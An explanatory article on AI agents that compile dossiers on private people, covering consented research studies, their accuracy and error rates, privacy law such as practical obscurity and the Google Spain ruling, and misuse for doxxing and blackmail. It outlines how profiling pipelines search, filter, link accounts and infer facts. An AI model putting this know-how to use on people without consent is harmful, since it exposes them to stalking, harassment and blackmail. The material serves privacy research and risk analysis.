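# AI agents that compile dossiers on private people: capability, use in harassment and blackmail, and safeguards

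## What is a personal dossier, and what used to protect people from one?

A personal dossier is a document that gathers and interprets scattered facts about one person. Police forces, credit bureaus, newspapers and private detectives have long kept dossiers on people who interested them. Writing one took a trained person hours or days, so most people never had one written about them. Software can now do much of that work. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes dossiers using only sources that anyone can query online. According to a report on the research by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (*AI 已经能开盒所有人*, 2026), the dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 each.

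### Basic terms

The program is an agent, which is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools such as web search, a browser or code. To find out where an architect studied, for example, an agent might run a search, open the firm's staff page and follow a link to an old conference programme before answering. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent. The seed is the few facts an investigation starts from, such as a name and an employer.

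Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is investigation that uses only sources anyone can lawfully view or buy. A reporter who uses the shop signs in the background of a photograph to work out where it was taken is doing OSINT. Some sources cost money, including data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell personal data. People-search sites are data brokers that sell to anyone. A customer types in a name and pays for a list of past addresses and probable relatives.

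Doxxing is publishing someone's identifying or private details without consent, usually so that others can harass them. An example is posting a referee's home address after a disputed match. Barnett (2026) points out in *Doxxing Safety Pt I*, a guide for the US digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, that the person doing it can often find the address without hacking or breaking any rule. Doxxing is different from compiling a dossier, since many dossiers are never published and a doxxing post can be one line long.

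In a search for people or facts, precision is the share of the results that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct results that the search finds. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched pseudonymous online profiles that belonged to the same person, with up to 68% recall at 90% precision. Suppose a system with those rates is given 1,000 profiles, each with one true match. It would propose matches for about 756 of them, 680 right and 76 wrong, and none for the other 244. A stricter setting would produce fewer wrong matches but miss more of the true ones.

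### Practical obscurity

Most people leave a long trail online, including job histories, race results and photographs that friends have posted. Items that are usually harmless on their own may be harmful when combined. In the study by Paleka and colleagues, an agent's dossier on one volunteer included rough dates for a past relationship and for the current one, both drawn from online traces. Neither set of dates was revealing alone, but they overlapped, and the volunteer confirmed an infidelity that had seemed well hidden.

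Combining facts can also reveal who somebody is. Lermen and colleagues cite a result by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. Rough arithmetic helps explain the high figure. If a zip code's 10,000 residents were spread evenly over 80 years of birth dates and two genders, there would be 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations, nearly six for every resident. The chance that nobody else in the zip code shared a given resident's combination would be about e^(−10,000/58,400), or 84%. Real populations are less evenly spread, but thousands of Americans share any one of the three facts while hardly anyone shares all three. Movements are even more revealing. In mobile-phone data, knowing where someone was at four points in time was enough to single out 95% of people.

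Posts can identify a person even if they never include a name. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example. A student posts a screenshot of an acceptance e-mail from a security conference, with the personal details masked, and says it is their first paper. Another post from the same account praises the food near campus, and the platform shows the city it was posted from, which has only one university. The conference publishes its accepted papers with authors and affiliations, so the list contains the student's name. However, a large department might have several first authors on the list, and the investigator would then need another clue to choose between them.

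Dossiers on private people are not new in principle, but the labour of compiling them used to limit their use. People have what is called practical obscurity when facts about them are public but take too much work to find and combine. Someone who would gain a little from knowing about a neighbour, a rival or a former partner will not pay an investigator more than the knowledge is worth, and knowledge about the average person was never worth much. A fall in the price therefore exposes everyone whose secrets are worth more to somebody than the new price but less than the old one, which may be a very large group.

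The protection had gaps even before AI agents. Data brokers sold consumer profiles, facial-search services indexed photographs from across the web, and skilled investigators could identify a person from scattered clues. These methods required specialised datasets or many hours of human work, which people mostly reserved for valuable targets.

### How courts recognised it

The phrase "practical obscurity" comes from a dispute that began in 1978. A CBS reporter and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the rap sheets of four brothers, whose company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. They used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonments, and the public could already find such entries at courthouses and sheriffs' offices, one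 county at a time. The FBI released the dead brothers' sheets but withheld the surviving brother's.

In 1989 the US Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could withhold rap sheets on private citizens. According to *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), the U.S. Department of Justice's guidance to federal agencies, the justices found a strong privacy interest in the compilation even though the separate entries were public. They reasoned that if the information had been freely available, nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for it. They exempted these rap sheets from disclosure as a category, without weighing each case.

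This protection also made journalists' work harder. *Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009), an article in the Reporters Committee's own magazine, The News Media & The Law, presents the losing side's argument that a rap sheet can reveal something about the government as well as the person, because arrests that never lead to prosecution show how officials decide which cases to drop. In one later case, an appeals court refused to give a man documents he had already obtained through an earlier request, because he could not show that they were still freely available.

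The decision was also narrower than its language suggests. It allowed a federal agency to withhold its own compilation, but it did not forbid a private person from building the same file by visiting courthouses one by one. The only obstacles were travel and time. By 2004, Utah's Judicial Council was considering whether to put court records online, which would remove the need to travel. The council conceded that practical obscurity might prove "a quaint, Luddite notion" and defended its benefits, but recommended online access anyway.

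In Europe, the argument was about search engines. *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the CJEU, concerned a Spanish man. Searching for his name on Google brought up two newspaper pages from 1998 announcing a property auction to recover social security debts, though the matter had long since been settled. The newspaper had printed the notices on a ministry's order to attract bidders. Spain's data protection agency rejected his complaint against the newspaper but upheld his complaint against Google.

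The CJEU agreed that Google could have to remove the links even if the newspaper pages were lawful and stayed online. The judges reasoned that a search on a name gives any internet user a "structured overview" of the person's life, connecting facts that would otherwise be impossible or very hard to connect. They accepted that this could intrude on privacy more than the original publication did. Google, the European Commission and several governments had objected that people should not be able to remove links merely because they wanted the past forgotten. The court answered that a person need not prove harm. As a rule, the person's rights outweigh both the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the information by name, unless something such as the person's role in public life justifies keeping the links. Critics thought this gave too little weight to freedom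 of expression. The remedy applies only to searches on the person's name, so a search on other words may still lead to the page.

American law on police searches has its own version of the idea, called the mosaic theory. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable government searches. Judges used to examine each police step separately, but under the mosaic theory they consider the steps together. Anyone on the street may see a car go by, but a month of its journeys can show which doctor, church and lover the driver visits. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in 2010 about a car that police had tracked by GPS. The Supreme Court upheld the outcome in 2012 on the different ground that police had physically attached the device to the car.

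Later rulings moved towards protecting location data itself. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's phone-location records. *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, concerned only a few hours of location data, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. The Court again found a search, even though police had demanded the data "for only a limited time", according to a law firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026). A few hours of data hardly make a mosaic, so the mosaic theory now seems less necessary for protecting phone locations. It remains the obvious argument for protecting other public traces that reveal little until someone combines them. But the Fourth Amendment restrains only the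 state, so it doesn't stop a jealous former partner from using an agent to combine those traces.

### Contextual integrity

According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, passing on a fact can violate privacy even when the fact is already public. People share information within settings, such as a clinic, a workplace or a circle of friends, and each setting has norms about where the information may go next. Passing information on violates privacy when it breaks those norms.

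Five things describe a flow of information: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is passed, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. If a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence and the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the subject and type of information stay the same, but the recipient has changed and the information is no longer passed in confidence.

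Chen and colleagues apply this to profiling by agents. A university newsletter announces the winners of a scholarship to celebrate them and advertise the university. A stranger who copies the announcement into a profile changes both who receives the information and what it is used for. The university sees no privacy violation in the announcement and has little wish to delete it, and the winner cannot easily force it to. Chen and colleagues call the result "context collapse", in which information meant for one audience ends up serving another.

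Contextual integrity fits the Google ruling well, because a notice published in 1998 to attract bidders no longer served that purpose in search results sixteen years later. It fits the American decision on rap sheets less well. Under the theory, whether a flow of information is acceptable depends partly on who receives it, but the Supreme Court held that a requester's identity and purpose do not affect what an agency must release.

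The norms are the weak point because people disagree about them, they shift as technology changes, and investigative reporters deliberately break them. Nissenbaum therefore presumes that a new flow of information is wrong if it breaches a norm, unless there are good enough reasons for it.

### Misuse and legitimate use

Doxxing, reputational attack and blackmail require different information from a dossier. A doxxer needs only a current address, phone number or workplace, or the real name behind a pseudonym, so most of a 12,800-word document would be surplus. Publishing the wrong address still causes harm, because harassers will target whoever lives there.

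A reputational attack is an attempt to damage someone's standing with an employer, a community or the public. The attacker wants old posts, affiliations, quarrels and lawsuits, but most of all a story that connects them, so the interpretation in a dossier matters more than any single fact in it. The story need not be true, because a few details that readers can check may be enough to make them believe accusations they can't check.

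Blackmail is more demanding because the blackmailer offers silence in exchange for money or obedience. This requires a fact that few people know, some idea of whom the target most wants to keep it from, and a way to reach both the target and that person. The overlapping relationships in the study by Paleka and colleagues are an example of such a fact, and a dossier that also maps a person's family and coworkers supplies much of the other information. Publishing the secret would remove the threat, so a blackmailer has good reason to keep the dossier private.

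The same skill has ordinary and valuable uses. The journalists who wanted the rap sheets were looking into an alleged link between a family firm and a congressman. Companies do due diligence by checking a prospective partner or director for lawsuits, debts and undisclosed interests before signing anything. Someone about to meet a stranger from a dating app may want to check that the name, job and photographs belong to the same person.

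People can also investigate themselves. Chen and colleagues present their profiling agent, which costs under $3 a run, as a tool for this. They reason that people who cannot prevent strangers from collecting public information about them may at least want to learn what is exposed, where it came from and how serious it is. Such a tool will profile anyone whose name the user enters, unless the company running it checks that the name is the user's own. A similar problem arises when someone looks into a person they are dating, because a cautious person and a stalker can start with the same information and ask for the same facts.

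## How does an agent turn a name into a dossier?

An operator gives IcebergExplorer, a profiling agent from Chen and colleagues, a person's full name and their employer or university. The agent searches the web in rounds, keeps a list of facts about the person, and uses the facts from each round to choose the next searches.

Investigators already had software for parts of this job, such as programs that check many sites for a username or draw diagrams of how people and organisations connect. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, describes these older tools as predictable but inflexible, each built for a single stage of the work. According to *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026), they also produce false matches and need frequent repair as websites change. An analyst still has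 to combine the fragments, infer what no source states and decide what matters.

A language model can take over much of that interpretation because it can read pages it has never seen and follow instructions in ordinary language. The threat depends heavily on how much human work remains. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) distinguishes fully automated profiling from semi-automated profiling, which would probably do much worse on a person's unfiltered activity. Removing the human makes profiling cheaper and lets one operator profile many people.

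### Three tiers of facts

Chen and colleagues sort facts into three tiers by how much inference and combination it takes to find them. The top tier holds facts that a source states outright, such as an e-mail address on a staff page. A keyword search is enough to find these.

The middle tier holds facts that a single source implies but doesn't state. Working out such a fact is called attribute inference. In an example that Chen and colleagues borrow from earlier research, a blogger complains about waiting to make a hook turn on the way to work and about the price of "34d" in a shop, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Drivers associate hook turns with Melbourne, 34D is a bra size, and *Twin Peaks* first aired in 1990. From these clues, a language model can infer that the blogger is a woman of about 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne.

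The deepest tier holds facts that can be found only by combining several sources. The masked acceptance e-mail described earlier is an example. The student's posts supported two middle-tier inferences, one about the paper and one about the university, but neither gave a name. The name came from comparing those inferences with the conference's public list of papers. That list doesn't mention the social media account, so the new fact is the connection between the name and the account.

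For one of the researchers' volunteers, the agent found a hobby account through a personal homepage. Posts from cafés near work, weekend posts from a second city and reviews of expensive restaurants were harmless individually, but the agent combined them to work out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and the volunteer's approximate wealth, all of which the volunteer confirmed.

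Chen and colleagues also asked 60 people to rate how invasive each tier would feel in six situations, including dating, online gaming and dealings with people at work. The ratings rose with each tier. The tiers measure how hard information is to find, however, rather than how harmful it is. On a seven-point sensitivity scale, the same people rated location 6.9 and contact details 6.8, although either may be publicly visible on a web page. They rated professional accomplishments 3.1. They also disagreed widely about whether a stranger who systematically collects public information is invading privacy at all.

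### Finding the right person

With only a seed, an agent has few good searches to run, so IcebergExplorer writes new ones in every round, based on the seed, the facts found so far and the model's notes on what is missing. If it learns that someone studied computer science, for instance, it may look for code they have published. Older username checkers can only repeat the lookups their programmers built in. The seed stays in the model's input throughout so that an ambiguous clue is less likely to lead the search to someone else.

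*Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, by Lin, Pi and colleagues, describes a pipeline built at the University of California, San Diego, for the harder task of starting from a name alone. Before collecting anything, the pipeline records any details the request contains about the intended person, such as aliases, occupations or places. Later stages compare new material against that record.

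A mistake about identity at this stage makes the rest of the dossier unreliable. *mimeo* (2026), a harmless system that turns experts' published work into reference material for AI agents, gives the example of merging an economist with a basketball coach. The software runs one search and asks a language model whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user must choose a candidate before the work continues.

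Librarians and database companies have a similar problem with researchers who share a name. Older systems used classifiers trained on bibliographic records. *LEAD* (2025) describes a newer approach in which language-model agents translate names, search the web and compare the resulting profiles. This gives the agents far more context, some of which can mislead them. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, used two language models to judge whether pairs of similar author names belonged to the same person. Both models were confident that seven pairs matched, but a manual review found that one of the seven was wrong. The two researchers had different Korean given names, but the models gave too much weight to their shared co-authors.

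Seven pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, but the type of error matters for dossiers. Relatives and colleagues with similar names are also likely to share addresses, employers and friends, so an agent that relies on these overlaps may be most confident when it is confusing two people who know each other.

### Gathering pages and filtering noise

A search engine returns far more pages than an agent can practically read, so IcebergExplorer starts with the short extract under each search result. A language model scores the extract for its relevance to the target, how much it would add to the known facts, and how likely the page is to contain something valuable. The agent fetches only the pages that score well enough. A keyword filter can roughly estimate relevance, but it can't detect when a page repeats a known fact in different words.

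The model then cuts each fetched page down to the passages, images and links that concern the target, and applies a stricter identity test to what is left. Links from pages that pass join the list of pages to visit, so one personal homepage can lead to several other sources. This two-step design mostly saves money, since full pages are long and the operator pays for every word the model reads.

In the San Diego pipeline, a planning model assigns work to specialised tools, including ones for scholarly records, organisations and general web search, and several run at once. Another check then determines whether the evidence is good and complete enough to stop collecting. Lin and colleagues excluded private accounts, leaked data, data brokers and anything behind a paywall or login. They also kept every raw result, which a careless operator has no particular reason to do, so they could trace a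 wrong statement in the final report back to the stage where it arose.

### Extracting facts and linking accounts

Once the agent has the right pages, language models are very good at extracting facts from them. Casoria and Romano tested a system that read the Facebook and LinkedIn profiles of 14 cybersecurity professionals. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 97.3%, far higher than the scores of programs that used fixed patterns or older name-recognition methods. The participants also rated the system's inferences about them, such as their communication style, at 4.73 out of 5. All of them had public profiles on both platforms, so the study mainly tested reading, which is easier than finding scattered traces of someone.

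Agents can use more than text. IcebergExplorer passes photographs to a model that transcribes writing in the background, notes geographical clues and looks for other people who might confirm a relationship. Paleka and colleagues' agent inferred programmers' time zones from records of their code changes.

People often link their own accounts. A programmer's profile page may link to a social media account, or someone may use the same unusual username everywhere. In one San Diego test, the pipeline joined two profiles because the usernames matched exactly and the names were consistent. Older software can also find matching usernames, but it can't easily judge whether they belong to the same person. If the accounts share no username or link, a model can compare what their owners have written. Lermen and colleagues studied this kind of matching.

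### Resolving contradictions and writing the report

Sources often contain conflicting information about a person. A conference page may list an old employer, and one university may appear under three different names. An agent that just added each new fact to a list would soon describe the same person as holding two incompatible jobs.

IcebergExplorer's model compares new evidence with the existing list of facts and decides whether to add a fact, replace an old one or delete one that the evidence contradicts. At the end of each round, it looks for deepest-tier conclusions across all the facts and identifies gaps for the next round to fill. The model uses those conclusions as input when it next updates the list, which helps it connect sources but also means that a wrong guess in one round could affect how it interprets evidence in the next.

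Lin and colleagues put more effort into this stage. Their system stores people, institutions and publications as points in a graph, with lines between them for relationships such as employment or co-authorship. A cleanup step merges different names for the same thing, gives each point a consistent type, removes duplicate relationships and chooses between conflicting values. Values rank higher if several independent sources support them and they fit the neighbouring facts. When those rules don't settle a conflict, a language model picks the value.

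The model then writes the report. It retrieves the stored evidence for each section, drafts an outline and text, checks the claims against the evidence and revises sections with weak support. Typical reports ran to about 24 pages with citations. Older OSINT tools usually left an analyst to reconcile the findings and write them up.

Researchers know less about how reliable agents are at verification and reporting than at collection and analysis. Palmieri and colleagues found that few studies examined these last two stages. Many studies warned of hallucination, in which a model states something false or unsupported as fact, but only one had measured how often an OSINT system hallucinated. The rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce.

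### How well IcebergExplorer worked

For their main test, Chen and colleagues obtained consent from 30 first authors of papers at a recent computer science conference. Each search started from the person's full name and main affiliation. The researchers compared IcebergExplorer with ordinary chatbots, with and without web search, and with commercial "deep research" products, which search and reason for several minutes before writing an answer. Three computer science PhD students did the same task by hand. Annotators then checked the facts. The table gives averages per person for some of the systems.

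| Method | Facts found | Facts correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, no web search | 2.9 | 0% | 14 seconds |
| GPT-4o with search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with Qwen3 | 19.2 | 78% | 2 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 minutes |
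| PhD students | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |

DeepSeek's failure without web access suggests that the models had not simply memorised these people during training. But search alone was not enough, since Meta AI's research mode returned about 18 facts per person and fewer than 1% were correct. GPT-4o with search and reasoning was as accurate as IcebergExplorer running on the same model but found about an eighth as many facts, so the agent's main advantage over a good chatbot was that it kept searching.

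The agent found far more facts than the students, but it also made mistakes, while they made none. A typical profile would contain about 89 correct facts and 7 wrong ones with Gemini, and about 80 correct and 21 wrong with GPT-4.1. The students were not professional investigators, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent would compare with professionals.

The number of facts also needs careful interpretation, because the annotators counted facts in the smallest pieces they could verify and academics leave long public records of papers and awards. Accomplishments and online profiles were the most common kinds of fact, while the agent found almost nothing about health or finances. Accuracy on personality and beliefs ranged from 21% with GPT-4.1 to 100% with GPT-4o. The annotators checked only what the systems had found, and nobody knew how many facts there were to find, so the test measured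 precision but not recall.

A second test used 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations, who checked the facts about themselves. IcebergExplorer, running on GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and 92% were correct, compared with 79% for GPT-4.1 in the first test. One possible reason for the difference is that volunteers could confirm things about their own lives that an outside annotator could not. Only 70% of the web addresses given as sources were accurate and clearly about the right person.

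The headline claim of over 90% accuracy in under 10 minutes for less than $3 fits this second test best. But the reported price is for Gemini, which took 21 minutes per person in the first test. The claim is still plausible, because GPT-4o was quick and accurate in that test and used fewer tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and an agent using a current model would probably do better.

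### How the San Diego pipeline compared

In February 2026, Lin and colleagues tested their pipeline on ten consenting people, using Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. A human analyst researched the same people with no time limit, and each person corrected the analyst's list of facts about them. The researchers then scored the pipeline against the corrected lists. They also ran a version without the graph cleanup to see what it contributed.

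| Method | Precision | Recall | Fields with contradictions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 81% | 73% | 18% | 1.5 hours |
| Without graph cleanup | 67% | 70% | 42% | 2 hours |
| Human analyst | 95% | 93% | 0% | 4.2 hours |

The cleanup hardly changed how much the pipeline found, but it removed more than half of the contradictions. Much of the difficulty in writing a dossier seems to be reconciling facts after collecting them. Some conflicts remained. One report left traces of several American and European universities unresolved, and an apparent link to a startup rested on a single repost.

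The San Diego analyst beat the pipeline on everything except speed, whereas IcebergExplorer found about six times as many facts as the PhD students. This difference may come more from the tests than from the agents. The analyst could keep working until the profile seemed complete, and the scoring covered a fixed set of fields, so extra minor details earned no credit. The pipeline also started with less information.

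Ten people is a very small sample, and most of them evidently had extensive academic or professional records online. Lin and colleagues describe the subjects as members of their own team in one place and as volunteers in another, and they call their findings qualitative. The difference between the results with and without cleanup is probably more informative than the exact percentages.

### Six causes of exposure

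Chen and colleagues attribute the exposure to six properties of public information. One is persistence, which means that copies survive in archives and mirrors after someone deletes the original. Another is linkability, which means that an investigator can easily connect traces from different parts of a person's life, often through a reused username or a link on a homepage. A third is identifiability, which means that a few details are enough to single the person out. A distinctive username does this much better than a name like John Smith.

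Machines can search material that looks unsearchable to the person who posted it. A platform may index the writing on a whiteboard in a photograph, for example. Files can also carry hidden details about who made them, how and where. Of 49 PDFs that IcebergExplorer collected, 15 revealed an author this way, and 7 of 49 images still held camera data, which can include a location.

Inferability means that a person's behaviour reveals things they never wrote down, such as political views that show in the accounts they follow. Composability means that details that are harmless separately become revealing when combined. For example, someone's workplace and public gym check-ins may be enough to work out when they travel and by which route.

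The categories overlap. A rare username, for example, makes a person easier to identify and their accounts easier to link. Language models have changed inferability and composability the most. Exploiting these used to require a person to read everything and think about it, and agents now do that work for a few dollars. Persistence, linkability, readability and identifiability already helped anyone with a search engine and some patience.

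People control only part of this material. University and academic websites supplied a large share of the evidence in the first test. In the second, three-quarters of the volunteers learned of information that had gone online without their consent, and all of them said they could not control what the agent had found.

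## How do agents compare with professional investigators?

Chen and colleagues compared their agent with PhD students, but Paleka and colleagues hired three private investigators. The investigators and an agent answered the same intrusive questions about the families, relationships and locations of seven consenting volunteers. In a second study, the agent wrote full dossiers on about 140 volunteers, 89 of whom read and rated their own.

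### The contest

The researchers set 88 questions in advance, 12 to 13 per volunteer. The investigators charged an average of $72 an hour and worked for about four hours. Antipov (2026) reports that the investigators could use their normal tools, paid databases and AI services, in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, an article for the Russian security site SecurityLab.

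The agent started with a name and enough detail to distinguish the volunteer from others with the same name. It could search social networks, public registers and commercial databases, including services that index leaked data, but it had no access to closed government or corporate systems. Anyone online can query the leak-indexing services, and through them the agent could draw on more than the volunteers and their friends had posted.

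The table gives average results per volunteer. The last column assumes that each volunteer had an equal share of the questions.

| | Cost | Questions answered correctly | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | $284 | 55% | $41 |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% | $2.30 |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% | $7 |

The investigators' $284 pays for just under four hours at $72 an hour, so it apparently covers their time and little or nothing for their databases. The agent matched their score for about an eighteenth of that amount. Raising its budget from $16 to $70 produced about three more correct answers per volunteer. These cost nearly $19 each, eight times as much as the earlier ones but still less than half the investigators' average cost per answer.

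The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could. Time may explain much of this. Investigators had four hours for about a dozen questions, or roughly 20 minutes each, so they had to abandon most leads that looked unpromising, while an agent can follow many of them with little effort. For example, Paleka and colleagues' agent sometimes looked for subdomains by trying many possible names to see which existed. A subdomain is a separate part of a website with its own address, and the owner may never have linked to it. An investigator with the right software could do the same, but would rarely think it worthwhile for one question about a private person.

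### Was it a fair comparison?

The investigators could not interview anyone, visit places or consult records that exist only offline. Antipov notes that the researchers acknowledge this disadvantage. It matters most for the kind of question they asked, because a neighbour can often quickly say who lives in a house and who has moved out. The result therefore applies to desk research. A law firm preparing for a trial would also want fieldwork, which an agent can't yet do. Someone with a grudge against a person in another country would probably never have paid for fieldwork.

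The investigators also had limited time, and their 55% score reflects about four hours of work. The San Diego analyst, who was under no time pressure, found 93% of the facts on a corrected list, so 55% should not be read as the most that a professional can find. More hours would presumably have raised the investigators' score, but also their cost, and the agent scored 78% for a quarter of what they had already cost.

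The three investigators were allowed to use AI, which also complicates the comparison. An investigator who knew how to run a good agent could have started from its answers and spent the four hours checking them, but these three evidently did not get that much out of the AI services available to them. Their scores reflect how three particular people work now, and investigators may score differently once more of them use their own agents.

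Seven volunteers is a very small sample. If the 88 questions were independent, the margin of error on a score of 55% would be about 10 percentage points. But questions about the same person are not independent, because they are all harder to answer if that person stays off the internet. If the correlation between those answers were 0.2, the margin would grow to about 19 points. The gap between the agent and the investigators is more reliable than either score alone, since they all researched the same seven people, but it could still be considerably larger or smaller with other volunteers or investigators.

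The volunteers may also have been unusual. People who let strangers investigate them probably have less to hide than average, which would leave less to find. They may also spend more time online, which would make them easier to research. These effects work in opposite directions, and we can't tell which is stronger from a contest with seven volunteers.

A percentage of correct answers also does not distinguish blanks from wrong answers. Giving a client a stranger's home address may do a great deal of damage, while reporting that no address was found does none. Someone choosing between an agent and an investigator would want to know how often each gives a wrong answer with confidence, and the dossiers are better evidence of that than the contest.

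### The dossier study

For the dossiers, the agent could report whatever it found. The study followed an ethics review, and the volunteers gave informed consent. The 89 who read their whole dossier and completed a survey rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. They were rating the document as a whole, so the score doesn't mean that 82% of the statements were true. Some may have marked their dossier down for one bad mistake or forgiven several small ones.

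About 50 of the volunteers did not reach the survey. Reading 12,800 words takes around an hour, and some people may have found their dossier too dull to finish, while others may have found it too upsetting. The bored readers would probably have reported fewer surprises than the people who finished, and the upset readers more, so it is hard to tell which way their absence affects the results.

The volunteers estimated that a person would need a median of 30 hours to produce something comparable, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. A few very high guesses would barely change the median. But most people have no experience of investigations, and the volunteers may have based their estimates partly on the length of the document. Writing 12,800 words at 500 finished words an hour would take more than 25 hours, before any research. Many malicious operators would not need most of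 that text, so 30 hours may overstate how much human work the agent saves them.

The surprising findings, of which the median volunteer counted 11, are harder to explain away. About 80% reported at least one striking discovery, but the press accounts disagree about what the volunteers meant. Antipov says they thought the fact would be extremely hard to find, whereas 爱范儿 says they were shocked by it. These are different claims, because people can be shocked by an easily found fact that they had forgotten was online.

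Many of the findings concerned family. The agent discovered that one volunteer was related to a senior military officer, which the volunteer had not made public. Another dossier mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution. A third described a father who had disappeared years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know. The volunteers had agreed to be investigated, but a dossier on one person inevitably covers other people. Some of the traces the agent used had also come from relatives and acquaintances.

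The agent also reconstructed people's travels, linked people to their anonymous accounts and found their homes. One volunteer was certain that the address in the dossier appeared nowhere online and concluded that the agent must have inferred it. The agent may have done so by combining clues from several sources, but people seldom know everything that data brokers hold about them, so the volunteer's certainty is weak evidence that no source listed the address.

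In the survey, 27% of the volunteers, or about 24 people, thought that the information could seriously harm them or people close to them. The share among the general public could well be higher, because people with dangerous secrets have a strong reason not to volunteer. On the other hand, a study of this kind may attract people who already worry about privacy, and more of the volunteers thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people than thought they should usually help. The question was also about potential harm. Whether a fact does any damage depends on who obtains it, and in this study each dossier went to the person it described.

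### How many statements were false

The dossiers received a rating of 8.2 for accuracy, even though almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in theirs. A dossier contains so many statements that even a low error rate is likely to produce at least one mistake. In a detailed check of the dossiers on 20 volunteers, about 3% of the statements were false, and about another 2% could not be confirmed or ruled out.

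Suppose a dossier makes 300 separate statements, or about one for every 43 words. At an error rate of 3%, nine of them would be false on average. If every statement has the same 3% chance of being false, and an error in one makes an error in another no more or less likely, the chance that all 300 are true is:

0.97³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001

Only about one dossier in 9,300 would be free of errors. Even a short dossier of 50 statements would be entirely correct only 22% of the time.

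Errors are not independent, however. If an agent attaches a stranger's account to its subject, most of the facts it takes from that account will be false. If false statements came in groups of three, a dossier of 300 statements would average three groups, and about 5% of dossiers would contain no errors. This is much closer to the roughly 3% of volunteers who found no error, although some of them may have overlooked one and others may have had shorter dossiers. Clustering makes an error-free dossier more likely, but it also means that an occasional dossier will be wrong about a large part of someone's life.

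Most errors are probably harmless, such as a wrong graduation year, but 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed could have caused serious harm. At that rate, the same imaginary dossier would contain slightly more than one potentially serious falsehood on average. If such errors were independent, about 69% of dossiers would contain at least one. The estimate is rough because it combines two percentages that may vary a lot between people.

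The agent's 3% error rate isn't high by human standards. In the San Diego tests, 5% of the facts the analyst collected were wrong, although the two studies counted facts differently. The agent's dossiers contain many errors mainly because they contain so many statements. An investigator who reports 50 facts and gets 5% of them wrong gives the client two or three errors, compared with nine in the agent's longer dossier.

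Length also makes the errors harder to notice. A reader who checks ten of the 300 statements at random has about a 74% chance of finding nothing wrong, and a reader who finds nothing wrong will understandably trust the other 290. Only the subject is well placed to spot the mistakes, and outside a study like this one the subject usually won't see the dossier.

### Mistaken identity

An agent that identifies its target correctly can still misidentify the target's parents, siblings or partner when it adds them to the dossier. It often has much less information about them than the operator supplied about the target. One volunteer's family had opened a Facebook account for its pet cat, and the agent concluded that the cat was the volunteer's sister.

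The agent was probably right that the account belonged to the household. A pet's account may well use the family's surname, show the inside of their home and have relatives among its contacts. The agent's mistake was to assume that the account represented a person. Finding more connections to the family would not have corrected this, because the connections were presumably real. The agent needed to look for evidence of a person, such as a school or a job, and notice that there wasn't any.

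Confusing two people is more serious when a court record is involved. Suppose two men in the same town share a name, and one has a fraud conviction. The court record gives a name and a town but no photograph, so an agent researching the innocent man might add it to his dossier, next to his real employer and address. A reader who followed the citations would find that the conviction, the employer and the address were all genuine. Only the link between the conviction and the other two facts is false, and no source states that link, so the reader has no citation to check.

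### Over-inference

Over-inference means drawing a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. It is hard to separate from what makes agents useful to an investigator, because an agent has to infer things no source states to make discoveries like the volunteer's overlapping relationships. Some of these inferences will be wrong, and the reader can't check them by looking up the answer in a source.

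In one dossier, the agent wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating professional achievements, an accusation that the volunteer said could end a career. An agent might make this mistake by searching for confirmation of an award, finding none and concluding that the person lied. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the awards people list are fake, and that a search confirms 70% of the real ones and none of the fakes. Out of 1,000 awards, 335 would go unconfirmed: all 50 fakes and 285 of the 950 real ones. An unconfirmed award would therefore still have an 85% chance of being real, so a failed search justifies slightly more suspicion but comes nowhere near justifying an accusation.

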